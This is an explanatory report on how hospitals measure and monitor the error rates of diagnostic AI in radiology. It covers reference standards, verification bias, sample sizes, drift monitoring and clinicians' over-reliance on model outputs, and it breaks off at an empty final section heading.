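# Auditability and the deployment of diagnostic AI: measuring errors in radiology, and how far clinicians rely on model outputs

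## Diagnostic AI in radiology and the question of auditability

Diagnostic AI in radiology is a form of predictive AI, meaning a model that outputs a classification, score or risk estimate for a case. It analyses a medical image, such as an X-ray, mammogram or CT scan, and might flag a suspected bleed, score how likely a lump is to be cancer, or estimate a patient's future risk. US regulators have cleared hundreds of these products and most British radiology departments now use AI in some form, yet a doctor still reads almost every image and signs the report. One explanation is that once a hospital starts using a model, people outside the company that built it cannot easily tell how often it is wrong. Other explanations include malpractice law, what health insurers pay for, and how much of a radiologist's work does not involve reading images.

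### What radiologists do, and where the software fits

The Royal College of Radiologists' *The state of the diagnostic imaging and cancer workforce in England* describes radiologists as doctors who use imaging to diagnose and monitor disease, and who also perform minimally invasive procedures under image guidance. An examination usually begins with a request from another doctor. The radiologist may review the request and adjust the scan settings, and a technologist acquires the images. The radiologist then reads them with the patient's history in mind and writes a report on which the requesting doctor acts. According to the Works in Progress essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2012 study of staff radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time on direct image interpretation. The study included meals, teaching and procedures in the total time, so the share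 will be higher for a radiologist who mostly reads.

Most models perform one task on one type of image. A model that detects lung nodules on a chest CT will not report a broken rib on the same scan, which requires another model. A hospital can run dozens of these models on the same image, but they produce a list of separate results rather than a description of the whole image.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts radiology AI products into device types by what they do. Detection software (under "medical image analyzers") marks places on the image that may be abnormal. Diagnostic software characterises a lesion, for instance by scoring how strongly it suggests cancer, and another type combines detection and diagnosis. Triage and notification software reorders the queue so that a scan with a suspected stroke reaches a radiologist sooner. All of these are built for assistive use,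 in which a clinician reads every case and signs the report. In autonomous use, some results go out without a clinician reading the image. One of the few products cleared for this is IDx-DR, an eye-care product that looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. It is limited to adults not previously diagnosed with the condition, and it must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist if the photographs are poor.

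The consequences of the same mistake differ across these settings. If detection software misses a bleed, the radiologist may still see it. If triage software misses it, the radiologist sees it late. If an autonomous system misses it, the patient may be sent home undiagnosed.

### Auditability, explainability and transparency

A model is auditable if someone other than its developer can measure how often, and on which cases, it is wrong while in use. Errors need to be measured in use because accuracy can fall in a new setting. Works in Progress cites drops of as much as 20 percentage points when a tool is given data from hospitals other than the one that supplied its test images. Auditors also need to know which cases the model gets wrong, because an average can hide errors concentrated in one group of patients. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages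 because of the bright streaks they leave on the image. A hospital that knew only the model's overall accuracy would have no reason to distrust its results for patients who had just had surgery. Measuring these errors requires a reference standard, the evidence treated as the truth about a case, such as a biopsy, later follow-up or the verdict of an expert panel.

Explainability differs from auditability in that it concerns whether anyone can show the reasons for a single output. Most image-reading models are neural networks, which typically do not show how they reached a decision, according to Knowable Magazine, so a radiologist who disagrees with one has little to argue against. Measuring a model's error rate doesn't require those reasons, only the model's outputs and the truth about the same patients. Transparency about training data is a third property, and concerns whether the developer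 discloses which images, from which patients and scanners, the model learned from. This disclosure helps people guess where a model will fail (training sets tend to hold fewer cases from children, women and ethnic minorities), but it doesn't replace counting the model's errors.

Diagnostic software can be audited even if it gives almost no explanation for its outputs. In the late 1990s, American clinics began to use software that marked mammograms without giving reasons, but researchers could still measure its effects. They analysed 430,000 screening mammograms taken at 43 community clinics between 1998 and 2002, and found that the seven clinics that had adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies than before but found no more cancer. This was an audit of the software and the doctors together, since the outcomes depended on what the doctors did with the marks.

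CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, was trained on more than 100,000 X-rays and outperformed a panel of radiologists in testing. A hospital cannot work out the model's error rate on its own patients from these public facts. It could measure that rate itself, because the model is free and runs on a single consumer graphics card, but only if it had good records of which patients turned out to have pneumonia. Auditability therefore depends on the hospital's records as well as on the model.

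### Ten thousand screening examinations

Medicine uses several kinds of error rate, and they differ greatly when a disease is rare. Suppose that 10,000 people attend cancer screening and 60 of them have cancer. A hypothetical AI flags 90% of the people with cancer (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the people without it (its specificity).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
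| AI clears | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The AI finds 54 cancers, misses 6 and raises 994 false alarms. Its false discovery rate, the share of flagged cases that do not have the disease, is 994 out of 1,048, or about 95%. Its false omission rate, the share of cleared cases that have the disease, is 6 out of 8,952, or about 0.07%.

The false discovery rate of 95% follows from the rarity of the disease. Knowable Magazine points out that when a condition is uncommon, most people tested don't have it, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more false positives than true ones. Here a person's chance of cancer rises from 0.6% before the test to about 5% after a flag, so a flag is informative even though 19 in 20 are wrong.

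The six missed cancers are 10% of all the cancers but 0.07% of the people the AI cleared, so they can sound serious or trivial depending on the denominator. A vendor could honestly quote either number. Overall accuracy is less useful than either. It is 90% in this example, but a program that cleared everybody would score 99.4% and find no cancer.

The rates in the rows also depend on how common cancer is among the patients. If the same AI assesses 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom have cancer, as might happen in a clinic for people with symptoms, it finds 900 cancers, misses 100 and raises 900 false alarms. The false discovery rate falls to 50% and the false omission rate rises to about 1.2%, while sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. So a hospital cannot use another site's figures for these two rates, even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity at both sites.

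False alarms are much easier to audit than missed cancers, because a flag leads to further tests, which tend to reveal the error. The six missed cancers are among the 8,952 examinations the model cleared, roughly one in every 1,500, and nothing about those examinations prompts anyone to look again. A radiologist who also reads every cleared case may catch some of the six, which is the usual argument for human review as a safeguard. But clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice against other available evidence. When they defer to the AI's all-clear, they catch fewer of the missed cancers, and the hospital's records contain fewer disagreements that an auditor could use to find the AI's errors.

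### Authorisation, use and employment

The most common measure of progress in this field is the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations on the list through December 2025, of which 42 date from before 2016 and 331 from 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a separate analysis of the same list by Pouyan Golshani and a colleague, in which radiology accounts for 1,094 of the total, or 76.5%. Nearly all of the devices, 1,376, came through the 510(k) route, which relies on a device's similarity to a product already on the market. Radiology's share fell from a peak of 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

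Lee and Youn's figure of 1,094 counts authorisations rather than distinct diagnostic AI products, so an updated version of a device with its own submission number adds another record. Many records also cover software that makes no diagnosis. When the FDA added 211 devices in July 2025, the most common product code was for automated image processing, with 58 clearances, as Carey noted in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The count may also miss some products, since the FDA says that its list is not comprehensive.

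More importantly, an authorised device may have no customers. The best recent figures on use come from Britain, where the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% the year before. The college's census had a 100% response rate, which is rare in this literature. The 75% includes uses such as staff scheduling and report drafting. The more relevant figure for diagnostic AI is the 58% of departments that use it to help identify features of interest on scans. A department that runs a single model on some of its chest X-rays counts the same as one that runs ten models on everything, so the share of British scans that AI analyses could be far smaller than 58%.

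American figures are patchier. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists use AI at all. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that about 47% of 215 surveyed members of the Society of Breast Imaging said they had implemented AI for detecting breast cancer, though people who answer a survey about AI may well be keener on it than those who do not. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) puts AI use at over 80% of physicians, but that figure covers all specialties and mostly reflects help with documentation and summaries, so it does not show how widely AI is used in imaging.

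Radiologists remain in demand, contrary to a well-known forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would soon do the job better. Knowable Magazine reports that he expected this within five years; Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports five to ten years, a period that ends in 2026. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and radiologists' average pay was $520,000, over 48% higher than in 2015. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports a 32% shortfall of consultant radiologists, with demand for complex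 imaging growing by 9% in a year and the workforce by 4.3%. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly.

He was wrong about the jobs. It is harder to tell whether he was also wrong about the software, because an ageing population and growing demand for scans could keep radiologists busy even alongside very accurate models. Knowable Magazine says AI now matches or exceeds human physicians at reading images, while Works in Progress argues that models that win on benchmarks struggle to repeat that performance in hospitals. Much of this disagreement is about error rates in clinical use, which an audit would measure.

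### Three versions of the claim

The claim that poor auditability holds back diagnostic AI has three versions of decreasing strength. The British census counts heavily against the strongest version, that hospitals do not deploy AI because nobody can measure its errors. So does the history of mammography software. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, began paying for its use in 2001, and by 2010 clinics were using it on about 74% of US mammograms, although large studies had found little or no benefit. At most, unmeasured errors could be a reason hospitals deploy fewer models, or use them on fewer scans, than they otherwise would.

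A narrower version of the argument accepts that hospitals deploy AI but holds that unmeasured errors confine it to assistive use. If nobody can count the six cancers among the 8,952 cleared examinations, it is prudent to keep a radiologist reading all of them. The FDA's rules are consistent with this view. According to Works in Progress, the maker of an assistive tool has to match products already on sale, whereas the maker of an autonomous tool must show that it will reject scans outside its competence, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. In April 2026, the agency refused to exempt certain radiology AI from review before sale, citing variable performance and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. That petition concerned detection, diagnosis and triage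 tools, so it bears on autonomous reading only indirectly.

In the weakest version, auditability plays only a minor role, behind liability, payment and the scope of the job. On this view, a radiologist would still sign off on the diagnoses of even a thoroughly audited model, because malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed and somebody still has to plan the scans and discuss the results. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports one company's finding that reimbursement determines which imaging AI tools become widely used. This is a vendor's market report, and it doesn't address whether any of these tools could work alone.

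The adoption figures are consistent with either unmeasured errors or liability and payment being the main obstacle to autonomous reading, but further evidence could in principle distinguish the two explanations. If the main obstacle is unmeasured errors, autonomous reading should arrive first where somebody counts the misses, and insurers and regulators should relent as the results come in. If it is liability and payment, autonomous reading should arrive wherever somebody has accepted the legal risk and agreed a price, even if errors are poorly measured. IDx-DR fits both explanations, because it works under narrow conditions that make its errors easier to study, and its vendor promises to reimburse clinics for damages from its misclassifications if they follow the label. The two obstacles are also connected, because insurers' fear that one faulty algorithm could harm many patients at once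 is more reasonable when nobody can tell them how often the algorithm is wrong.

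## What it takes to measure a model's error rate

To find out how often a deployed model is wrong, an auditor chooses a set of cases, establishes the correct diagnosis for each, and compares it with the model's output. The auditor then breaks the errors down by type of patient and judges how much harm they could do. The hard parts are finding out whether patients the model cleared had a disease it missed, and gathering enough patients with a rare disease to estimate the error rate reliably.

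### The audit procedure

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes these steps in a form that both hospitals and developers can follow. It adapts an existing framework for auditing AI inside companies, keeping the five stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Its running example is a model that detects hip fractures on emergency patients' X-rays. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a co-author, had previously audited that model with other colleagues.

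Scoping means writing down what the model is for and what should improve if it works. For the hip-fracture model, a detected fracture would lead to admission under an orthopaedic team, and the hoped-for benefits included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. In the mapping stage, the auditor lists the ways the model, or the people and machines around it, could fail. The auditor then collects the "artifacts", which are the test data, the model or access to it, and any earlier evaluations.

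Commercial secrecy need not prevent an outside audit, provided the vendor lets the hospital run its own cases. Liu and colleagues give low priority to access to the complete training data, because a neural network can make almost no errors on the images it learned from and still do badly on new ones. Companies rarely share a model's code, but an auditor can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and recording the outputs, for instance through a web portal. The hip-fracture audit had much fuller access, including to the model and its design documents. Oakden-Rayner had also co-written an earlier paper on detecting hip fractures with neural networks, so the example is closer to a developer's audit than to one by an outside hospital.

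The test cases should resemble the patients on whom the hospital will use the model, and none should come from the training data. Patients whose diagnosis is already certain are an unusual group, so a test should not rely on them alone. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of research on thyroid nodules, notes that studies generally had tissue results only for nodules that surgeons had removed. Doctors tend to leave harmless-looking nodules in place, so a model tested on the removed ones will probably look better than it would across all patients who need a decision.

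The comparison depends on a threshold. Most image-reading models produce a score, and the developer picks the score above which the model flags a case. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which combines performance at every threshold and is 1.0 for a perfect model and 0.5 for one that guesses. A model can have a high AUC and a badly placed threshold. If a new scanner lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but fewer diseased cases would cross the threshold. An audit therefore has to test the threshold that the hospital will use. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that in the hip-fracture audit, sensitivity decreased at the threshold fixed in advance, which was one of the barriers to using the model on patients.

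### Reference standards

All of this assumes the auditor knows which patients have the disease. Four reference standards are common in imaging, and the more trustworthy ones tend to be slow, expensive or available for only some patients.

| Reference standard | Delay | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Days to weeks | High, and invasive for the patient | Doctors order it mainly for patients who already look suspicious |
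| Follow-up | Months to years | Low per patient if records are linked, high if staff must trace people | Patients move or never return, and a later cancer may not have been present at the scan |
| Expert panel | Days to weeks | Several specialists' time | Experts disagree, and can all miss what the image does not show |
| Signed report | None | Almost nothing | It contains one radiologist's errors, and AI advice may have influenced it |

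Breast screening programmes systematically use follow-up by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Outside these programmes, a hospital usually has only the signed report for most patients.

The choice of standard can change the result a great deal. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which one algorithm had a sensitivity of 82.7% when judged against a consensus of radiologists reading the same X-rays, but 69.6% when judged against a standard based on CT scans, which show much that an X-ray does not. The higher figure describes how well the algorithm finds what careful readers can see on an X-ray, while the lower one comes closer to how often it finds what the patient has. A hospital that wanted to send patients home based on the algorithm's output would care more about the lower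 figure.

Errors in the reference standard can also make a model look better or worse than it is. In the example of 10,000 screening examinations, the AI misses 6 of the 60 cancers. If the radiologists missed the same six, an audit against their signed reports would give the AI a sensitivity of 100%. If they missed six cancers that the AI had caught, the audit would count those six correct flags as false alarms. An audit against signed reports measures agreement with radiologists, so it cannot show that a model is better than they are.

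### Five tools in one hospital

Developers call their reference labels the "ground truth". Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied what happened when a hospital examined where those labels came from. They spent 11 months in 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital, observing 31 meetings at which senior radiologists evaluated five AI tools and interviewing the people involved. The tools had impressive reported results, such as an AUC of 0.93 for the mammography tool, 0.11 above that of radiologists. The hospital then ran its own pilot studies, for which it had to create its own reference labels.

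| Tool | Developers' reference standard | Hospital's reference standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Moved forward |
| Brain tumour outlines on MRI | One of four experts, with revisions by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Moved forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists | Moved forward |
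| Cancer on mammograms | Biopsy within 120 days | One breast radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis at one year | One radiologist for most cases, biopsy or three-month follow-up for the rest | Unclear |

None of the five tools met expectations in the pilots. Looking for reasons, the evaluators first found fault with the developers' comparisons. For the mammography tool, radiologists had read each image without the patient's earlier mammograms so that humans and AI had the same information. The profession would regard that as malpractice in routine care. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and did not use the patient's history.

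The evaluators then began to doubt their own labels. Radiologists estimate a child's bone age by matching a hand X-ray to an atlas, but they use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. Several accepted ways of drawing a brain tumour's border gave different outlines, and when the team projected one of its own reference outlines, some of those present thought it was poor. "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?" one evaluator asked. Biopsies and long-term records could in principle settle the question for breast cancer, but the hospital did not pay for that level of evidence.

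The pilots therefore could not show whether a poor score was due to the tool or the labels. For the two breast tools, the hospital's reference standard was weaker than the developers', so a disappointing score in the pilot is not good evidence that the published figures were wrong. The pilots also took place at a single hospital and tested software from 2019. Newer models may well be more accurate, but that would not improve the labels a hospital uses to check them.

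The hospital's later decisions suggest that unmeasured errors do not necessarily prevent adoption. Three tools moved towards possible use although nobody had a clear figure for their accuracy. Two of them, for bone age and brain tumours, had no independent correct answer to be measured against. One evaluator thought the existing method of measuring tumours was so bad that almost anything would be an improvement. The chest tool would only reorder the queue, so the evaluators could tolerate some X-rays being wrongly marked as urgent. The breast tools stalled because the hospital could not establish a benefit that would justify new diagnostic errors or, for ultrasound, slower reading. The consequences of a mistake and the quality of the current method seem to have mattered at least as much as whether anyone could measure the error rate.

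### Verification bias

Even an excellent reference standard gives a misleading error rate if doctors apply it mostly to the patients the model flagged. Suppose that in the screening example all 1,048 flagged people have further tests, which confirm 54 cancers. Of the six people whose cancers the AI missed, the hospital records a diagnosis for only one, who returns with a lump. The hospital now knows of 55 cancers, of which the AI found 54, so the AI's apparent sensitivity is 54/55, or 98%, while its true sensitivity is 90%. The apparent false omission rate, 1 in 8,952, is a sixth of the real one.

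This distortion is called verification bias, and it would make a much worse model look accurate too. An AI that found only 40 of the 60 cancers would still have an apparent sensitivity of about 92% if one in six of the cancers it missed was later discovered.

The problem is much older than modern AI. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 diagnostic studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them. Studies of AI have inherited it. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, calls verification bias the main limitation of their reference standards, because only seven linked the women with negative screens to a cancer registry. (The same review credits eleven of the studies with including interval cancers, which is hard to reconcile with that count.)

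Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised the standard correction, which estimates how much disease there is among the people nobody checked. It takes the share of checked people who turned out to have the disease, separately for flagged and cleared cases, and applies each share to the whole of that group:

*estimated sensitivity = (F × f) / (F × f + C × c)*

Here *F* and *C* are the numbers of people the test flagged and cleared, and *f* and *c* are the shares with the disease among those in each group who had the reference test.

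Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example with 500 people. Imaging flags 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 it clears, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the people with biopsies gives a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%. The correction assumes that, within each group, cancer is as common in people without biopsies as in those with them. That gives 67 cancers among the 100 flagged people and 50 among the 400 cleared, so estimated sensitivity drops to 67/117, or 57%. In real data from *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of needle sampling for breast cancer, the correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

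The correction assumes that, once the test result is known, nothing else about a patient affects whether that patient gets checked. Ordinary hospital records routinely violate this assumption, because people whom a test has cleared mostly come back when something seems wrong. Suppose the one missed cancer found in the screening example was among 50 cleared people who returned with symptoms. The formula would apply that rate of 1 in 50 to all 8,952 cleared people and give an estimate of 179 missed cancers. The estimated sensitivity would then be 23%, compared with 98% uncorrected and a true value of 90%. Cronin and Vickers describe an extended method that allows for other reasons for checking, such as clinical findings, but only if those reasons were recorded.

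An auditor can satisfy the assumption by choosing cleared patients at random and establishing whether they have cancer, but so few do that a sample may miss them all. If the auditor checked 895 of the 8,952 cleared patients, a tenth of them, there would be about a 53% chance of finding none of the six cancers, and the estimated sensitivity would be 100%. Finding one would give an estimate of 84% and finding two would give 73%, so no possible result would match the true sensitivity of 90%.

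Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in simulations and in published studies. They simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth received the reference test, and the corrected results were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people. In one published study of a test for cervical cancer, the corrected sensitivity was 100%, and one more missed case would have lowered it to 70%. The correction was much more stable in a heart-scan study with 14,273 participants and 32 known misses, where changing the number of misses to 25 or 40 moved the sensitivity by only about three points. The correction works when the data contain a reasonable number of misses, but a good screening test produces few.

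Courts face a version of this problem with bail. In several American states, including New Jersey, judges receive a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Courts can observe the outcome only for defendants who are released. If judges detain people partly for reasons that the score leaves out, the released defendants with high scores may be quite different from the detained ones, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how the detained would have behaved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is worse than the medical case in one respect, because a hospital could re-examine the patients its model cleared, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Courts adopted the scores anyway, which counts against the view that unmeasured errors prevent deployment. Judges still make the decision,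 however, so unmeasured errors may still keep a model in an advisory role.

### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose now that an auditor could learn the truth about every patient. The number of patients needed to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

*n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²*

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 139 cancers, since only people with cancer count towards sensitivity. At 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, the auditor needs about 23,000 examinations to find that many. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) gives a cancer detection rate of 0.3% to 0.7% for screening mammography, so the auditor could need between about 20,000 and 46,000 examinations. A margin of 2 points would take 865 cancers, or around 144,000 examinations at 6 per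 1,000.

Specificity is far easier to measure. By the same formula, the auditor needs 139 people without cancer, and a screening clinic might see that many in a few days. This is another reason why hospitals tend to know more about a model's false alarms than about its misses. Measuring sensitivity takes fewer patients where disease is common. In a clinic where one patient in ten has cancer, the auditor would need about 1,400 patients.

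An easier way to measure a screening model's error rate is to take 139 known cancers from the archive, mix them with healthy cases and run the model on all of them. This gives a precise figure, but the test includes only cancers that somebody found. It leaves out the cancers that everyone missed, which may be the ones the model misses too.

### Breaking the errors down

Measuring errors within a subgroup requires more examinations. If a tenth of patients belong to a group, and cancer is as common among them as among everyone else, an auditor needs about 230,000 examinations in total to get the same precision for that group. Smaller samples leave more uncertainty. In Ting and colleagues' evaluation of a retinal AI system, which Liu and colleagues reproduce, fewer than 30 eyes among participants in the Beijing Eye Study needed referral. The system's sensitivity there was 94.4%, with a confidence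 interval from 72.7% to 99.9%, so it might have caught nearly every case or missed a quarter of them. The breakdown was more useful where the numbers were larger. The system's specificity was about 73% in a study of Malay adults in Singapore and 92% at an eye hospital, so its rate of false alarms among people who didn't need referral was more than three times as high in the Singapore study.

Testing many subgroups also produces some alarming results by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as hypotheses to confirm in a larger sample. Similarly, Reddy, a radiology trainee, calls an underpowered breakdown "noise dressed up as rigor" in the essay *When Accuracy is Not Enough*.

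Precise estimates need these numbers, but an audit can find a severe failure with far fewer cases. The hip-fracture model had an overall error rate of 2.5%. The auditor looked through the individual errors and repeatedly found hips with abnormal bones or joints, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. The team then labelled every such hip in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them. Even with only 20 of these hips, 10 errors would have put the true rate somewhere between 27% and 73%, far above 2.5%. So few cases would not be enough to show that sensitivity in one group of patients is 85% rather than 90%, a difference that could still matter if the group is large.

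The auditor also has to think of the right group to check. Liu and colleagues describe a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with an overall AUC of 0.87. Its AUC was 0.94 on X-rays showing a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and 0.77 on the rest. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment, so it did worse on patients who had not yet been treated, who stood to gain most from a diagnosis. A breakdown by age, sex and ethnicity isn't designed to find this problem, and hospital databases don't usually label X-rays by whether a drain is visible. Somebody who knew how doctors treat a collapsed lung had to suspect the problem and then label the images.

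### Judging the harm

A hospital cannot decide whether to use a model from its error rate alone. Liu and colleagues rank possible failures with a "risk priority number", which combines how severe a failure would be, how often it would occur and how likely staff are to detect it before it does damage. The hip-fracture audit scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death) and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). It left out detection because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures in their normal work, so the scores would all have been similar. The number only helps an auditor decide what to look into first, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of safety.

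The hospital can then keep the model with more human checking, stop using it for certain patients or withdraw it. For hips with deformed bones, the proposed remedy was further monitoring and possibly excluding such patients, but exclusion works only if someone can identify them before the model reads the X-ray. Any of these decisions should depend partly on how well doctors do without the model. Hospitals seldom know that, so they may reject a model for errors that their own radiologists make just as often. Liu and colleagues point out that British screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease routinely monitor the accuracy of their human readers, but that most other diagnostic tasks have no such monitoring.

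A hospital can also agree in advance on a minimum level of performance below which it will switch the model off. Chance makes such a rule hard to apply when disease is rare. A clinic might screen 10,000 people a year, find out about all 60 cancers among them, and withdraw its AI if measured sensitivity falls below 85%. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this test by chance about one year in 14, and one whose true sensitivity had dropped to 80% would pass about one year in five.

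## How hospitals monitor AI after installation

An audit measures a model at one point in time, but its accuracy can drift when a hospital replaces a scanner, updates software or starts to see different patients. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a case from breast screening in its guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). After a routine software upgrade to the mammography system at one site, the AI's recall rate tripled and it flagged nearly 50% of examinations. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, so the AI's old threshold no longer suited them. A new threshold returned the recall rate to normal while sensitivity stayed high.

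The site could spot this problem without knowing which women had cancer. Much monitoring relies on indirect signals like this one, because they are available within days.

### Tracking inputs and outputs

The most basic check is whether a model is still receiving scans. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 algorithms it built for its own use. Weekly counts showed that two had stopped running. In one case, somebody had changed the description of a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the computer systems had cut off the algorithm's images, and Mayo retired it because it already had an alternative.

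Mayo released the first of these algorithms in 2019 but began monitoring them in earnest only in spring 2024. Nearly all of them outline organs or process images rather than diagnose disease, which makes their errors easier to see. For three of them, Mayo keeps the outlines staff have corrected and can compare them with the AI's originals. This comparison is not possible when a model misses a bleed, because there is no outline to correct.

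A hospital can also check whether incoming images, or the model's outputs, have started to differ from earlier ones. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried both on old chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts, using two commercial AI products. Some of the team work for the company behind the monitoring platform. At the first trust, the platform flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of those had a real quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. The team had set the threshold to flag nearly a tenth of images anyway, so the number of flags isn't evidence that incoming images had changed.

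The platform monitored the outputs with a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations until they become hard to attribute to chance. Suppose a model should report a certain finding on 10% of X-rays, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a report have doubled. In the standard version, each positive output adds 0.60 to a running total, each negative one subtracts 0.10, and the total cannot fall below zero. If the model reports the finding at the expected rate, the total stays low because most outputs are negative. If the odds double, the total climbs until it crosses a limit and triggers an alert.

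Luis and colleagues adjusted the expected rate for each patient's age and sex. The charts produced alerts for three findings from one product and one finding from the other. Some alerts may be due to chance, because each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alert and the team ran separate charts for every finding, product and direction of change. The analysis covered only one trust because the platform kept raw data for 30 days, and the second trust's data had expired before the team extracted them. A hospital investigating a fault months later would have the same problem.

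Tracking outputs is a poor way to find missed disease when the disease is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 screening examinations, the AI flags 1,048 people, of whom 54 have cancer. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, it would miss 24 people with cancer instead of 6, but the total flagged would drop only to 1,030. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 30 from one group of 10,000 people to the next, so the drop could go unnoticed.

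### Re-running a fixed test set

A hospital can keep a set of images with settled diagnoses and run the model on them after every update. Since the images stay the same, any difference in the results must come from the software. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a similar comparison for a tool that measures lung nodules on chest CT. After an update, staff compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The versions detected different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their measurements differed enough to change decisions about follow-up.

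That comparison could not by itself show which version was right, so the test set needs settled diagnoses. It also needs enough diseased cases to give a precise result, but the hospital has to collect them only once. The main weakness is that archived images don't change when the hospital's equipment or patients do. The mammography upgrade would not have changed the AI's results for mammograms already in the archive, so the model would have passed this test while flagging nearly half of the women who came for screening.

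### Comparing the AI with the signed report

Hospitals can better estimate an AI's error rate by comparing its output with the radiologist's signed report. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. Their most common way of monitoring AI was to compare its results with past reports by hand. Software, including language models, can extract the diagnoses from reports, which would make it practical to check every scan. Automated methods were much less common among those interviewed, even though the study had selected radiologists with experience of or an interest in AI.

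Extraction software can misread a report, but a more serious problem is that the radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing it. Suppose that 1,000 patients have cancer, and the AI flags 900 of them and misses 100. Radiologists reading without the AI would catch 70 of the 100. Radiologists who have seen the AI's negative result catch only 40. If they also confirm all 900 cancers that the AI flagged, an audit against their reports gives these results:

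| How radiologists treat the AI's negative result | AI misses recorded | Cancers nobody reports | AI's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| They read without seeing it | 70 | 30 | 900/970, or 93% |
| They see it and partly rely on it | 40 | 60 | 900/940, or 96% |
| They always accept it | 0 | 100 | 900/900, or 100% |

The AI's true sensitivity is 90% in every row, but the audit makes it look best in the last row, where the most patients go undiagnosed. If radiologists gradually relied on the AI more, the recorded errors would fall from 70 to 40, and the hospital might conclude that the software had improved.

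Unlike verification bias, this problem arises even when a radiologist has looked at every scan, because the AI has influenced the radiologist's judgement. It can also hide false alarms. If a radiologist accepts a false flag, the report repeats it and the audit counts the flag as correct, unless a later test shows otherwise.

Luis and colleagues found that readers at one of two trusts agreed with the AI more often over time, which might reflect growing reliance. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 chest X-rays over ten sessions, accepting or rejecting all of the AI's findings on each one. At the first trust, where experienced radiographers had dedicated sessions, agreement started at about 72% and showed no upward trend. At the second, where senior trainees fitted the reviews around their normal duties, agreement rose from about 70% to a little over 80%, according to the fitted model.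 The trainees may have become too trusting, or they may have learned that the AI was usually right. The two explanations can't be separated without the true diagnoses. No individual reader's change was large enough to cross the chart's limits.

### Reading a sample without the AI

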